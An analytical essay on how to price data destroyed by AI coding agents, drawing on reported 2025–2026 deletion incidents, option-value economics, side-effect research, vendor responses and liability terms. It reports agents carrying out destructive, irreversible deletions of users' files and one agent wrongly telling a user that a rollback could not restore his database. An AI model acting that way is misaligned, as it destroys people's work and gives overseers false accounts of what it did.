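In the published accounts of the main 2025 deletions, no owner puts a price on the lost data, and no reporter or company asks for one. Lemkin published what he was charged and how many hours he spent. In an interview with The Register, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the Antigravity photographer spoke of wanting others to be more cautious. The Mac user whose home directory was deleted in December wrote "So much work lost…" but gave no amount.

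Owners in other cases usually measure the loss in time. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe reports losing a week's work. That figure would have been a useful start on estimating re-creation cost, but nobody followed it up. Google apologised for the inconvenience and directed the user to a bug-report tool, but didn't ask what the web application was for or how long rebuilding it would take.

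A Cursor user's report, *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, describes precisely how the files were lost, but not what they were worth. The user had asked the agent to rename about 883 JPEG images. The agent wrote its script for the bash shell but ran it in zsh, where the part that built each name came out empty. Every image received the same name and replaced the one before it, much as in the Gemini CLI case, until only one file of about 50 kilobytes remained.

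The user found no local snapshots and called the loss critical and irreversible. The report doesn't describe the pictures, except to say that each new name was supposed to keep a "bag number", so they could be product shots of handbags or records of numbered samples. If they showed handbags still in stock, the owner could photograph the bags again at a fairly predictable cost. If they showed samples that no longer exist, the pictures couldn't be replaced.

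Cursor's form has fields for the operating system, the software version and the AI model, but none for what the user lost. A staff member offered sympathy and sensible recovery advice, but didn't ask what the images were worth either. The advice included checking the camera or phone that took the pictures. That might have turned up larger originals, because 50 kilobytes is small for a photograph and the images may have been reduced copies.

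One owner did address the price. *A Severe Warning to Developers*, a Google forum post signed by Winifred, calls the cost of a deletion by Gemini 3.1 Pro "incalculable". The agent had wiped the databases of a trading system after a month of development. According to the same post, though, off-site backups preserved 80% of the project, and Claude Code rebuilt the critical remaining part in one hour on a $20 subscription. Assuming Winifred's time is worth $100 an hour, that part of the loss comes to $120.

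Winifred is right that the price of a subscription can't measure a month's creative work, but most of that work survived, so it isn't part of the loss. The historical trading signals and market snapshots are harder to price. The post lists them as destroyed without explaining whether the backups covered them. A data supplier might sell the market history again, but the system's own past signals could be impossible to reproduce if they depended on settings that had since changed.

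Claude Cowork deleted a family's photographs in early 2026. Nick Davidov told the story, but his wife had taken the photos, more than 15,000 by NDTV's count, so she was the person to ask what they were worth. A commenter quoted in Mint's *Claude AI nearly erases 15 years of photos* joked that the real benchmark was her level of forgiveness, but neither outlet reports a figure from her for the photos' value.

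After the photos came back, Davidov wrote that "all these years of paying for iCloud" had been worth it. Those fees don't measure what the photos were worth to the family. He learned of the feature that saved them only when he called Apple, so he can't have been paying for that protection.

Even when an owner gives a figure, it may not measure what the data was worth to them. *Man sues Adobe for a bug that deleted years of his work* (MacDailyNews, 2018) describes a case from before coding agents, in which Dave Cooper, a videographer, said that a command for clearing temporary files had erased about 100,000 clips. He put the cost of capturing and creating them at around $250,000, or $2.50 a clip, but he might have paid far more or far less than that to get them back. His lost chances to license the clips to clients were better evidence of their worth, but the article gives no figure for those.

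### The argument from missing backups

Cooper's lawsuit also drew a reply that people make after almost every deletion, that the owner should have kept a backup. MacDailyNews asked what the point was of keeping clips worth $250,000 with no backup, and advised him to "Backup or shaddup". In the Google forum, someone told Winifred, "You should have backups if it matters to you." As an argument about value, this means that backups are cheap and people protect what they value, so data with no backup can't have been worth much to its owner.

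The conclusion is too strong even if all three premises are true. A sensible owner buys a backup when it costs less than the worth of the data multiplied by the chance of losing it. Suppose a backup would cost Maya £60 a year in fees and attention, and she puts the chance of losing her photos at 2% a year. The backup is worth buying only if the photos are worth more than £3,000 to her, since 2% of £3,000 is £60. Her photos are worth £2,000 to her, so she can reasonably go without one.

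If she thinks the chance is one in a thousand, the threshold rises to £60,000. The missing backup therefore puts an upper limit on what the photos are worth to her, and that limit depends on her estimate of the risk. A critic who knows about the deletion will assume a higher risk than she did.

#### Whether there was no backup

Critics often misjudge these losses. Reddit users criticised the Antigravity photographer for working without backups, as Notebookcheck reported, although most of the deleted files were also on another drive. Winifred's critic wrote as if there were no backups, but most of the project was safe off-site.

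#### Whether backups are cheap

If the 883 images were all about the size of the surviving one, the whole set came to roughly 44 megabytes, and copying the folder as a backup would have taken seconds. The Cursor employee recommended making such a copy.

A lasting backup takes more effort. The owner has to choose what to copy, keep the copies up to date and, unlike PocketOS, store them where a command that deletes the original data can't delete them too. This may cost very little money but still take a fair amount of attention, especially from someone who has never set up a backup before.

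#### Whether people protect what they value

An owner can protect a file only if they know that it exists, that it is in danger, and that it has no safe copy. They may not know one or more of these things.

Some owners don't know about the danger. In the YouGov survey, 63% had heard of ransomware and 4.5% had experienced it. No comparable survey covers deletions by coding agents, but awareness in mid-2025 was probably much lower, because few cases had made the news. A user who had never heard of an agent emptying a home directory would have had no reason to guard against it, though most people know that disks fail and laptops get stolen.

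Others know about the danger but underestimate it. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues cite earlier research in which people consistently overestimated their ability to prevent a cyber-attack. A long run of good luck can make people similarly overconfident about agents. Zac Cook, who sells home loans, had been letting Claude Code work overnight with its permission prompts off since an earlier model, apparently without trouble. In October 2026, a faulty command emptied his C: drive.

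An owner may also believe that a safe copy exists when it doesn't. *No amount of redundancy matters* (Hunt, 2025) describes a software engineer, Abdelkader Boudih, who had copied ten years of work to several regions of Amazon's cloud. Amazon then closed the account that held it all, and restored the data only later. *Windows users keep losing files to OneDrive, and many don't know why* (Jacobs) reports that Microsoft's "Backup" feature can move files to the cloud without their owners noticing, and that turning it off can remove the files from both the computer and the cloud.

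Davidov made the opposite mistake. He believed no copy was left, because his wife had no Time Machine backup and iCloud had already synced the changed folders. If he had been right, the usual argument would have implied that 15 years of family photographs were worth little to him, yet he wrote that he had nearly had a heart attack.

Owners can't protect contents they have forgotten, either. In the invented case at the start, Ben agreed to delete a folder that held the only recordings of his late mother's voice. If he had forgotten they were there, his consent would show only how little he valued an old phone's files in general. Likewise, a missing backup doesn't show how much an owner valued files they had forgotten.

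Finally, some people know all this and still put off protecting their data. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the developer who lost 48,218 files in September 2026 admitted to "not properly using GitHub" and said the project should have had better version control. ITPro's *Data stored on mobiles and computers worth $682* quotes a manager at Kaspersky, which had surveyed users, saying that people value their data highly but do little to protect it. Kaspersky has an interest in that conclusion because it sells protection, but the surveys on ransomware give the conclusion some support.

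#### Backup habits and stated value

If people protect what they value, those who back up often should put a higher price on their files. Cartwright and colleagues' surveys of people in work offer a fair test, because everyone had to imagine having no backup. In the fixed-price survey, people who backed up more often were clearly more willing to pay for recovery. The open-question survey showed the same tendency, but it was weak and could be chance. Neither survey found a reliable link between how often people backed up and how much they wanted to be paid for deleting their files.

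Gassmann and colleagues point out that a different survey, about a ransom demand, had the opposite result. In that survey, people who backed up less often would pay more, presumably because they would be more likely to need the decryption key. Gassmann and colleagues suggest that people who keep backups may value their files more, and that this shows only when nobody can restore from a copy.

The critics are therefore partly right, since people who never make backups probably value their files somewhat less, on average, than people who make them every week. But the correlation is too weak to price one person's data, and it is weakest for willingness to accept, the figure that matters most for compensation.

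#### What a backup, or its absence, can establish

Having a backup is also weak evidence that the owner valued particular files. Lautier, in *Claude Code vide le disque C d'un utilisateur, son NAS le sauve*, reports that Cook got back 98% of his files from a storage device that copied his whole computer every evening. A full copy includes old installers as well as client records, so it doesn't show which files he cared about. The missing 2% might be junk or might include work the agent had done since the last evening copy.

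Cook also said that protection against such deletions should come with the tool, because not everyone who leaves an AI working overnight has a backup. His own backup may have made the risk seem acceptable, although Lautier doesn't report that he reasoned this way. If it did, switching off the prompts would show that he trusted the backup, and an assessor couldn't take it as a sign that he didn't care about the files.

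The argument is strongest when an owner understood the risk, knew what was in a folder, and left it out of a backup even though including it would have cost almost nothing extra. The Cursor user who lost most of a D: drive in January 2026 had kept most project files in Git and set Git to ignore others. Developers usually exclude files their software can regenerate, so an assessor could reasonably start by assuming that the ignored files were worth little. The assessor should still ask, because developers also exclude files that hold passwords and private settings, which can take days to replace.

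## Valuing uses that nobody had named before the deletion

Owners can only price the uses they think of. When an assessor asks Maya about her photos, she thinks of her child's first birthday, but not of the snapshot that shows her bicycle's serial number. If someone steals the bicycle after the photos are deleted, she can't get the number from the snapshot, and her answer to the assessor didn't account for that loss.

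### Files that owners have forgotten

UIC Engineering's *Clearing the Cloud* describes how Chris Kanich's research team asked people about ten files from their own Dropbox or Google Drive accounts. They had often forgotten storing the file or didn't know what it was. These people still had the files in front of them, whereas someone whose home directory has just disappeared has to list its contents from memory and will probably miss more.

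Forgotten files are often unwanted. Many of the participants were ambivalent about keeping theirs, though Kanich had expected to find "digital packrats" who would delete nothing. Khan, Tran and colleagues studied the risk of keeping forgotten files, which can expose their owners in a data breach. They showed 108 long-term users of the same two services some of their own files and asked how useful and sensitive each one was, and whether to keep, delete or protect it. An assessor who allows for the unnamed uses of deleted files should also allow for the risks that deletion removed, such as the theft of a passport scan.

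### Option value

Economists first worked on this problem for parks and hospitals. Weisbrod's *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (1964) introduced the idea that people will pay to keep a possible future use open. The term "option value" grew out of that paper.

*The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) retells Weisbrod's main example. A private owner runs a park with a unique attraction, such as giant sequoias, and charges every visitor the most that visitor would pay. If the park still loses money, the owner will close it. But other people would pay something to be able to visit one day, and the owner has no way to charge them. Weisbrod counted what these people would pay even if they never visited, because the option was worth something to them while they had it.

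Weisbrod thought option value would be significant when people use a thing rarely and unpredictably, and when restarting its supply would be very expensive. Another economist, Long, replied in 1967 that uniqueness was what mattered, since nobody needs to reserve something that has a good substitute. Reiling and Anderson accept all these conditions and another of Weisbrod's, that people can't buy the thing now and store it for later.

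Ben's recordings of his late mother meet the first three conditions. A program installer that its maker still offers for download does not meet the uniqueness condition, so its option value is close to zero. Data differs from a park on the storage condition because an owner can store a second copy of a file, and a surviving backup preserves the option to use the file later.

Economists also disagreed about whether to add option value to a thing's other value. Long called it "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus", meaning that people's expected benefit from future visits already contained the option. Consumer's surplus is the amount by which a thing's worth to its user exceeds its price. Lindsay answered that option value was more like an insurance premium, a payment for relief from uncertainty. Environmental economists now often use the term more narrowly. OECD's *Quasi-option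 value* defines it as the most people would pay in advance, not knowing how things will turn out, minus the surplus they can expect on average. Defined this way, it can be negative.

Long's warning applies to deleted files. If Maya says she would pay £300 to recover her photos, she may already have included something for uses she can't foresee. The assessor should ask her whether she has before adding a separate amount for those uses.

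### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, identified quasi-option value, which is the part of the value of delaying an irreversible decision that comes from being able to use what one learns in the meantime. Suppose a government is deciding whether to build on wild land, which can't be undone, and nobody yet knows how much the wild land is worth. If the government waits, it may learn the land's worth and can still choose whether to build.

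Henry developed the same idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974) and in a companion paper the same year. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (1996), Rauchs and Willinger state Henry's result as a rule that a rational person who expects better information before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today. They tested the rule with portfolio and investment choices, and their subjects' decisions strongly supported it. Someone who keeps old files "just in case" may therefore be behaving sensibly.

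Weisbrod's park visitors would pay for the option even if they learned nothing new before deciding whether to go. But quasi-option value is zero if the owner can't learn anything, or would make the same choice whatever they learned. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion, whereas the OECD ties the narrow form of option value to it.

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption often fits old files well. For example, a tax inspector's letter arrives whether or not the taxpayer still has the receipts.

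Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. Calling a deletion irreversible therefore gives little indication of how much was lost. Quasi-option value depends on whether the deletion rules out a choice the owner might later have wanted to make.

### An architect's archive

Leo, an invented architect, has an archive of drawings from finished projects. Deleting it now would save him £30 in storage fees, and deleting it next year would save £29. There is a 2% chance that a use worth £1,000 appears within the year, such as a former client needing the drawings to sell a house. In that case he would keep the archive and get the £1,000 instead of the £29.

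| Plan | Calculation | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | Fees saved | £30 |
| Delete next year, whatever happens | Fees saved | £29 |
| Keep for good, whatever happens | 0.02 × £1,000 | £20 |
| Wait a year, then keep the archive only if a client has asked | 0.02 × £1,000 + 0.98 × £29 | £48.42 |

If Leo can't learn anything during the year, waiting is worth £29, because the best he can do afterwards is still to delete the archive. Deleting it now is worth £30, so he should do that. If he will know by next year whether a client needs the drawings, waiting is worth £48.42, so he should keep them.

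*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting if you learn more in the meantime, minus the value of waiting if you don't. For Leo this is £48.42 − £29 = £19.42.

If a coding agent deletes the archive today, Leo loses a plan worth £48.42 but saves £30 in fees, so he is £18.42 worse off. Quasi-option value is £1 higher because it compares waiting with deleting next year. The terminology is unsettled, however. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the gain over the best choice Leo could commit to today, which is £18.42. Traeger calls that figure the Dixit-Pindyck option value, after two economists who studied business investment.

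Under either definition, an assessor shouldn't add quasi-option value to the £48.42, because that figure already includes the benefit of learning. The OECD makes the same point about environmental studies, some of which have wrongly listed quasi-option value as a separate part of a forest's or lake's value.

Waiting costs Leo only £1, so keeping the archive is worthwhile if the chance of a valuable use is above 1 in 971, or about 0.1%. But if the possible use were worth only £25, the quasi-option value would be zero, because Leo would delete the archive for £29 even after hearing from the client.

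Some owners face a similar choice after a deletion. Suppose the drawings were on an ordinary hard disk and a recovery firm charges more than Leo would pay today. He can wipe the disk and reuse it, or store it for a year and see whether he misses anything. Storing a solid-state drive preserves much less if the drive has already erased the deleted blocks.

### Evidence for the chance and the worth of a use

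The 2% and the £1,000 are made up. After a real deletion, an assessor would need evidence for both.

Leo could start with his own records, searching his email for old drawings he has sent to clients and checking his invoices for what they paid. But his own experience can't establish a chance as small as 2% a year. If that is the true figure, he has a 60% chance of seeing no such request in 25 years of practice. If he did see none in that time, the annual chance could still be anywhere from zero to about 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

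Comparable archives can fill this gap. A survey of 100 architects covering five years each would provide 500 years of experience, and at 2% a year it should turn up about ten requests. The sample should be representative, because architects who volunteer a story about old drawings have probably found a use for them. Their archives also need to resemble Leo's in age and type of project.

Many company servers have access logs, which record when a file was opened. These logs can show how often people return to files of a given age, though they also include openings by virus scanners and backup programs. They can't measure what an opening was worth. An engineer might open one drawing out of curiosity and another to settle a lawsuit, and the two entries would look the same.

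Failed searches after the deletion are the most direct evidence of uses nobody had named. Each time Leo looks for a file and can't find it, he could note the date, why he needed it, and what he did instead. If he paid a surveyor £400 to measure a house again, the receipt documents one such use. He should check that the missing file was in the deleted folder, perhaps against an old backup or a surviving index, because he may have misplaced it himself.

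A search diary will probably miss some losses, because people stop looking for files they know are gone and never look for files they don't remember having. Maya, for example, might tell the police that she has no record of her bicycle's serial number without searching for one.

### The loss on the day and the loss a year later

On the day of the deletion, Leo's expected loss is £18.42. A year later, he will know the actual result. If a client has asked for the drawings, he has lost £1,000 and saved £30, a net loss of £970. If nobody has asked, he is £1 better off, because he saved £30 in fees instead of £29. Weighted by their chances, these outcomes average a loss of £18.42.

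Both figures are legitimate if the assessor gives the date of the valuation. An insurer settling the claim in the first week has to use £18.42, while one settling after a year can use the actual outcome.

Mixing the two methods inflates the total. Suppose agents delete the archives of 1,000 architects like Leo, and 20 of them later hear from a client. Either method puts the total loss at £18,420. If an insurer pays £970 to each of those 20 and £18.42 to each of the others, it pays about £37,450, roughly twice the loss. This could easily happen, because owners who miss a file have a reason to come back and claim more, while the rest have no reason to return the money.

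Condemning the agent more harshly because of the £970 would be outcome bias, since it had the same information whether or not a client called eight months later.

### Can unnamed uses justify any figure?

A sceptic could object that this method lets an owner invent a loss of any size. If Leo says the possible use was worth £1 million, his expected loss rises to nearly £20,000.

The sceptic's arithmetic is right, but the increase doesn't come from quasi-option value. If the use is worth £1 million, Leo should keep the archive even if he expects to learn nothing, because a 2% chance of £1 million is worth £20,000. Learning adds only £28.42, by letting him delete the archive if the use doesn't appear. In this example quasi-option value can't exceed £29, the fees he could still save next year. The rest is the ordinary expected value of a £1 million use, and Leo needs evidence that such a use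 was possible.

Substitutes often reduce the expected loss further. If a client could have the house measured again for £400, the drawings are worth at most £400 for that purpose, and Leo's expected loss falls from £18.42 to £6.42.

The same reasoning applies to harms that nobody had named. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the archive would leak during the year and cost Leo £5,000. Keeping it then had an expected cost of £5, which reduces his loss from the deletion to £1.42. Reiling and Anderson make a similar point about dams. If a wild valley has option value, the dam's electricity may have some too, and an analyst should consider both.

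The few published estimates of quasi-option value are not much help in valuing deleted files. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than conventional valuation questions. But in a survey of 158 people about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa, the cost of committing now instead of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what people would pay on average. Neither result should be applied to deleted files as a percentage.

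If there is no evidence of how likely an unnamed use was or what it would have been worth, the assessor can list unnamed uses on a separate line and mark the amount as unknown. Entering a large guess would make the total look better supported than it is, and entering zero would also be a guess.

### Most stored data is never opened again

The second objection is that people rarely return to old files, so losing them does little harm. Leung, Pasupathy and colleagues recorded the traffic to two file servers at the storage company NetApp for about three months in 2007, in *Measurement and Analysis of Large-Scale Network File System Workloads*. More than 1,500 employees used the servers, which held over 22 terabytes of active data. A little over 90% of that data went untouched. Of the files that people opened, 65% were opened only once, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Most Network Data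 Sits Untouched* (2008).

Three months is too short to establish that data is never used. Employees who touched 10% of the data in one quarter might touch the same 10% every quarter, or they might touch a different 10% each time and get through everything in two and a half years. Leung and colleagues caution against extrapolating from short periods to longer ones. They also recorded only one of the two main protocols in use on the engineering server, so they would have missed some activity there.

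An archive can still have value even if the figure for unused files is correct. Leo's archive has a 98% chance of not being needed that year, but he should still keep it, just as people buy fire insurance even though most houses never burn down.

People can also easily confuse the chance of needing one file with the chance of needing something from the whole collection. If a folder holds 1,000 files, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being needed next year, the owner has about a 9.5% chance of needing at least one.

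The objection does affect the size of the estimate. If records from comparable archives show that people reopen one in a million files of a certain age, an assessor should use that rate, and for most folders the expected loss will be tiny. But the assessor can't use a low rate to identify the rare files that matter, such as The Mythic Society's irreplaceable photographs.

### How AI researchers tried to score lost options

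Years before coding agents were common, researchers studying AI agents met the related problem that a designer can't list everything an agent should leave alone. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of a robot that should avoid breaking vases while carrying a box and an agent that should avoid deleting files unnecessarily while removing a computer virus.

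Earlier methods penalised an agent if it could no longer return to its starting state. This gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead measured how many possible states of the world the agent had put out of reach:

> d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state s. R measures how easily the agent can reach s, from 0 (impossible) to 1. The simplest baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing.

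Suppose a computer holds two files, and the agent can delete files but can't recreate them. There are four possible states, depending on which files exist, and at the start the agent can reach all of them. After it deletes one file, it can no longer reach the two states that include that file, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If it deletes both, the penalty is 0.75. If a backup exists, every state remains reachable and the penalty is zero, or slightly above zero in the versions that count the delay.

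These numbers would work poorly as prices. With 10,000 files instead of two, deleting one still scores 0.5, and deleting ten scores 0.999. The formula also gives every state equal weight, so deleting a recording of Ben's mother scores the same as deleting an old installer.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) used goals instead of states, penalising an agent for changes in its ability to pursue a set of randomly chosen goals. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) found, to its authors' surprise, that preserving the ability to pursue a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects.

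Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues came closest to Weisbrod's idea in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). They argued that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment, and they rewarded the agent for keeping those later tasks possible. But an agent rewarded this way might take food away from a person to preserve future tasks involving the food. To prevent this, they counted only the tasks that would still have been possible if the agent had done nothing. A loss assessment needs the same limit, since a file the owner was about to delete anyway offers no future uses.

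The future-tasks method treats every possible goal as equally likely, so the designer doesn't have to list what people might want. But it also leaves out whatever makes one file more valuable than another. The method worked well for the researchers, who needed only a penalty that would steer an agent around a vase in a simple simulated grid.

Recent research on agents has mostly focused on whether an action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, cite relative reachability as a precedent and sort 536 software tools into five classes of reversibility. Even this simpler judgment is open to dispute, since only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft classes when one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with an AI's help. *POLAR* (2026) gives a score of zero to any action that irreversibly uses something up. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calculates a reversibility ratio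 for each task from the available tools before the agent starts. Such scores can help decide when an agent should ask for permission, but they would be the same for a folder of duplicates and the only copy of a family's photographs.

### Unnamed uses in the 2025 cases

No published account of the main 2025 deletions gave a monetary value for the lost data, so none included a value for uses that nobody had named before the deletion.

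In the Replit case, the question is mostly hypothetical because the rollback restored the records and, with them, their possible future uses. The exception is any real contacts that the agent had overwritten with invented people earlier in the week. If the rollback had failed, uses such as an event that SaaStr hadn't yet planned might have accounted for most of the records' value. That value would have shrunk each year as executives changed jobs.

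Gupta lost coding experiments to Gemini CLI while comparing it with another tool. He could probably have had an agent write similar programs again, so their option value may have been low. The Antigravity photographer's missing media files could have been worth more, since photographers can sell pictures years after taking them. Nobody has published a list of those files or of the contents of the deleted home directories.

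By December 2026 these owners had been without their files for about a year or more, long enough to notice some of what was missing. A reporter or researcher could ask each of them which files they had looked for and failed to find, and what they did instead. Even answers from owners who had missed nothing would be useful, though those owners might still need a lost file later. If the chance of needing something from the lost folder is 10% a year, nine owners in ten would need nothing from it in the first year.

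## What vendors admitted, changed and paid for

Of the three companies whose agents made the main 2025 deletions, only Replit publicly offered a user money, as a refund of its own fees. Google and Anthropic treated the reports that reached them as possible product faults. None of the three published a figure for what a user had lost.

### Responses to the 2025 deletions

Amjad Masad confirmed the Replit deletion after two days and attributed it to an agent in development reaching production data. NDTV lists, among the changes Replit promised, a chat-only planning mode that would let users discuss a project with the agent before it changes anything. Masad's only comment on the loss itself was that backups existed.

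Google does not appear to have commented publicly on the Gemini CLI deletion. The apology the press quoted came from the model. An agent's apology is not an admission by its vendor, because nobody at the company has checked the facts in it.

When The Register asked about the photographer's empty drive, a Google spokesperson replied that the company was "actively investigating what this developer encountered", but did not mention the missing files or compensation. Google does not appear to have published any findings.

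Google told Saw_Moe, who lost a week's work in Antigravity, that it had escalated the case to internal teams. The most practical help came from another user, who explained how to search for files that might be recoverable in Local History, a feature of the programming environment that keeps earlier versions of files.

Anthropic labelled Mike Wolak's October 2025 report "bug" and "area:security", according to Docker. The first label suggests that Anthropic saw a fault in the software and not just a careless user. The labels don't show how serious the loss was, because engineers use them to sort reports, and a report about an emptied scratch folder could have carried the same two. Docker also writes that vendors apologised publicly in several cases in its series, but it cites no apology for the Claude Code deletions.

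| Deletion in 2025 | Vendor on the cause | Vendor on the loss | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July | An agent in development reached production data | Backups existed | Refund offered, no sum named |
| Gemini CLI, July | No known statement | No known statement | None known |
| Claude Code, October | "Bug" and "area:security" labels | No known statement | None known |
| Antigravity, November | Under investigation | No known statement | None known |
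| Claude Code, December | No known statement | No known statement | None known |

The vendors may have had reasons not to ask what the data was worth. A company can look for the cause in its own logs, but it usually can't see what a deleted folder contained. Its lawyers might worry that any figure it published would be cited later in a claim. Still, without accepting liability, the company could use its support form to ask users how many hours of work they had lost.

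### What a refund and a product change measure

Suppose a coding agent deletes Maya's photos, worth £2,000 to her, and the vendor refunds the £20 she paid for a month's service. If she had been on a free plan, she would have lost the same photos, but a full refund would have been £0. The photographer may have been in this position, since Google was offering Antigravity free of charge in November 2025.

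Suppose the vendor adds a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of such a deletion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. For another user with photos worth £2,000, this reduces the expected loss by £1.60 a year. Across a million such users, the reduction is £1.6 million a year, so the vendor should probably build the safeguard. It would not compensate Maya for the photos she has already lost.

Anthropic's main change of this kind is auto mode. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each tool call for dangers such as mass file deletion before the call runs. It blocks risky calls and makes Claude try another approach. If Claude keeps attempting blocked actions, the user eventually gets a permission prompt.

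Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions* notes that Anthropic named no specific incident as the inspiration for auto mode, so the feature can't be read as an admission about the 2025 deletions. Anthropic also warned that the classifier may let risky actions through when the user's intent is ambiguous or when Claude knows too little about the user's system. One example might be a deletion meant for a cache folder that instead targets the root of a drive.

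In August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code on most plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in Anthropic's tests. If that result holds outside those tests, it weakens the argument that a user who clicked "approve" had a fair chance to stop a deletion.

A default does not protect someone who turns off permission checks, as Zac Cook had before he lost his C: drive in October 2026. Life.ru's *«Это же безумие»* reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied by recommending auto mode, which he thought would very probably have prevented the deletion.

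That advice is useful and may well be right, though a classifier could also misclassify a faulty PowerShell command. Cherny's reply, as Life.ru reports it, is about how to avoid another deletion and doesn't mention the roughly 2% of Cook's data that was still missing.

### Replit's later recovery features

Replit now describes two ways to recover a production database. One, point-in-time recovery, keeps a continuous history and lets the owner restore the database to any second within it. It is on by default, with a seven-day window. Any customer can shorten the window to as little as six hours or turn the feature off, and customers on the Pro, Teams and Enterprise plans can extend the window to 28 days.

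On 4 September 2026, Replit announced scheduled backups, which save one full copy a day if the owner turns them on. The Core plan keeps each copy for seven days, and the higher plans keep it for up to 28.

Replit has also changed what a rollback covers. In July 2025, a rollback restored Lemkin's live records. A checkpoint rollback now restores the code and the development database but never the production database. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore his database, which was false then but would be true of a production database today. A user who tried the same rollback now could lose recent development work without recovering the live data.

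The two features differ in how much data they can recover. If an agent empties the print shop's order database at 3 p.m. and the last daily backup ran at midnight, the backup is missing 15 hours of orders. Point-in-time recovery to the second before the command would restore nearly all of them. But if nobody noticed the deletion for ten days, the seven-day history would no longer go back far enough, while a backup kept for 28 days would still be available.

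After a point-in-time restore, the database owner can go back further but not forward again. An owner who is unsure when the damage happened should therefore try the latest plausible moment first and work backwards.

Replit skips scheduled backups for a database that has been idle for more than 24 hours. Backups resume at the next daily scheduled time, not when somebody reconnects. If an agent opened a project after two idle weeks, the old backups, which are kept for seven days, would already have expired, and the agent could delete the data before a new backup ran. Point-in-time recovery should cover that case if the owner has left it on.

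### Liability limits in the terms of service

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all "Actions", which include software manipulation and data processing that Claude carries out for the user. They limit Anthropic's total liability to $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater, so the limit is $120 for someone paying $20 a month. The version of 8 October 2025 was in force for all three of the main Claude Code deletions, assuming their users had individual accounts.

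The section that sets the $100 cap first rules out Anthropic's liability for all damages, including direct ones, as far as the law allows. The cap matters only if a court decides that Anthropic owes something despite that clause. Users also agree to cover Anthropic's costs from claims arising from their use of the service, which could matter if the deleted files belonged to a client.

Anthropic accepts more responsibility in its terms for UK consumers. Under those terms, it is liable for foreseeable loss from its negligence or breach of contract, up to £100 or six months' fees, and consumers keep any rights that the law doesn't let it limit. A £100 limit would cover between a tenth and a seventh of the average loss that Cartwright and colleagues recommended assuming.

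| Terms | Version | Limit on the vendor's liability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, general consumer terms | 8 October 2025 | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, UK consumers | 8 October 2025 | £100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, consumers in the European Economic Area | 8 October 2025 | €100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, commercial customers | June 2025 | 12 months' fees |
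| Replit, commercial customers | 26 February 2026 | 12 months' payments, for direct damages only |
| Replit, consumers | In force on 11 September 2026 | No liability, as far as the law allows |

Anthropic's European and UK terms contain the same reservation about statutory rights. Both bar commercial use and exclude liability for lost profits and business interruption.

Anthropic also tells users in its general terms not to rely on an Action without independently confirming its accuracy. This instruction fits poorly with auto mode, which exists so that users don't have to review every action, and even worse with `rm -rf`, which deletes files before anyone can check the result.

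Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that use the model through an API key. They exclude indirect and consequential damages, such as lost data. A customer might argue that files deleted by an agent are a direct loss that the exclusion doesn't cover, but the terms would still limit Anthropic's liability to 12 months' fees.

An unofficial copy of the Commercial Agreement that Replit updated on 26 February 2026 excludes loss of use, lost profits and interrupted business, and makes fees non-refundable. That version came too late for Lemkin, who had spent roughly $833 by 17 July, including the $25 plan. Under a similar limit, he could have claimed no more than that because he had been a customer for only about a week. A full refund would therefore have come close to the maximum, and would have covered about 4% of the $20,100 it might have cost to rebuild his contacts.

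ConductAtlas' *Limitation on all categories of damages* quotes Replit's consumer terms as excluding even direct damages. The site, which monitors terms of service, found this type of clause on 281 of the 343 platforms it follows, so such clauses are not unique to coding agents. The site also recorded a change in August 2026 that sends disputes to arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days.

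Google's terms for Antigravity make the user "solely responsible" for what an AI agent does, which rules out the shared responsibility the photographer had proposed.

### What EU law will count from 9 December 2026

Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new law on defective products, treats software as a product and lists the destruction or corruption of data as a kind of damage. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it doesn't cover the 2025 deletions. The 1985 directive it replaces covers damage to private property above €500 but doesn't mention data.

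The directive doesn't cover data that the owner uses for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately, so SaaStr's contacts would fall outside it. If a home directory was deleted, a court would have to separate family photos from client files. In the Greek photographer's case, it would have to know what the missing media files were.

Under the directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start), destroyed data does not automatically count as a material loss if the owner can get it back at no cost, for example from a backup. Otherwise the owner can claim the cost of recovery. The recitals don't specify whether a weekend of the owner's unpaid time counts as a cost.

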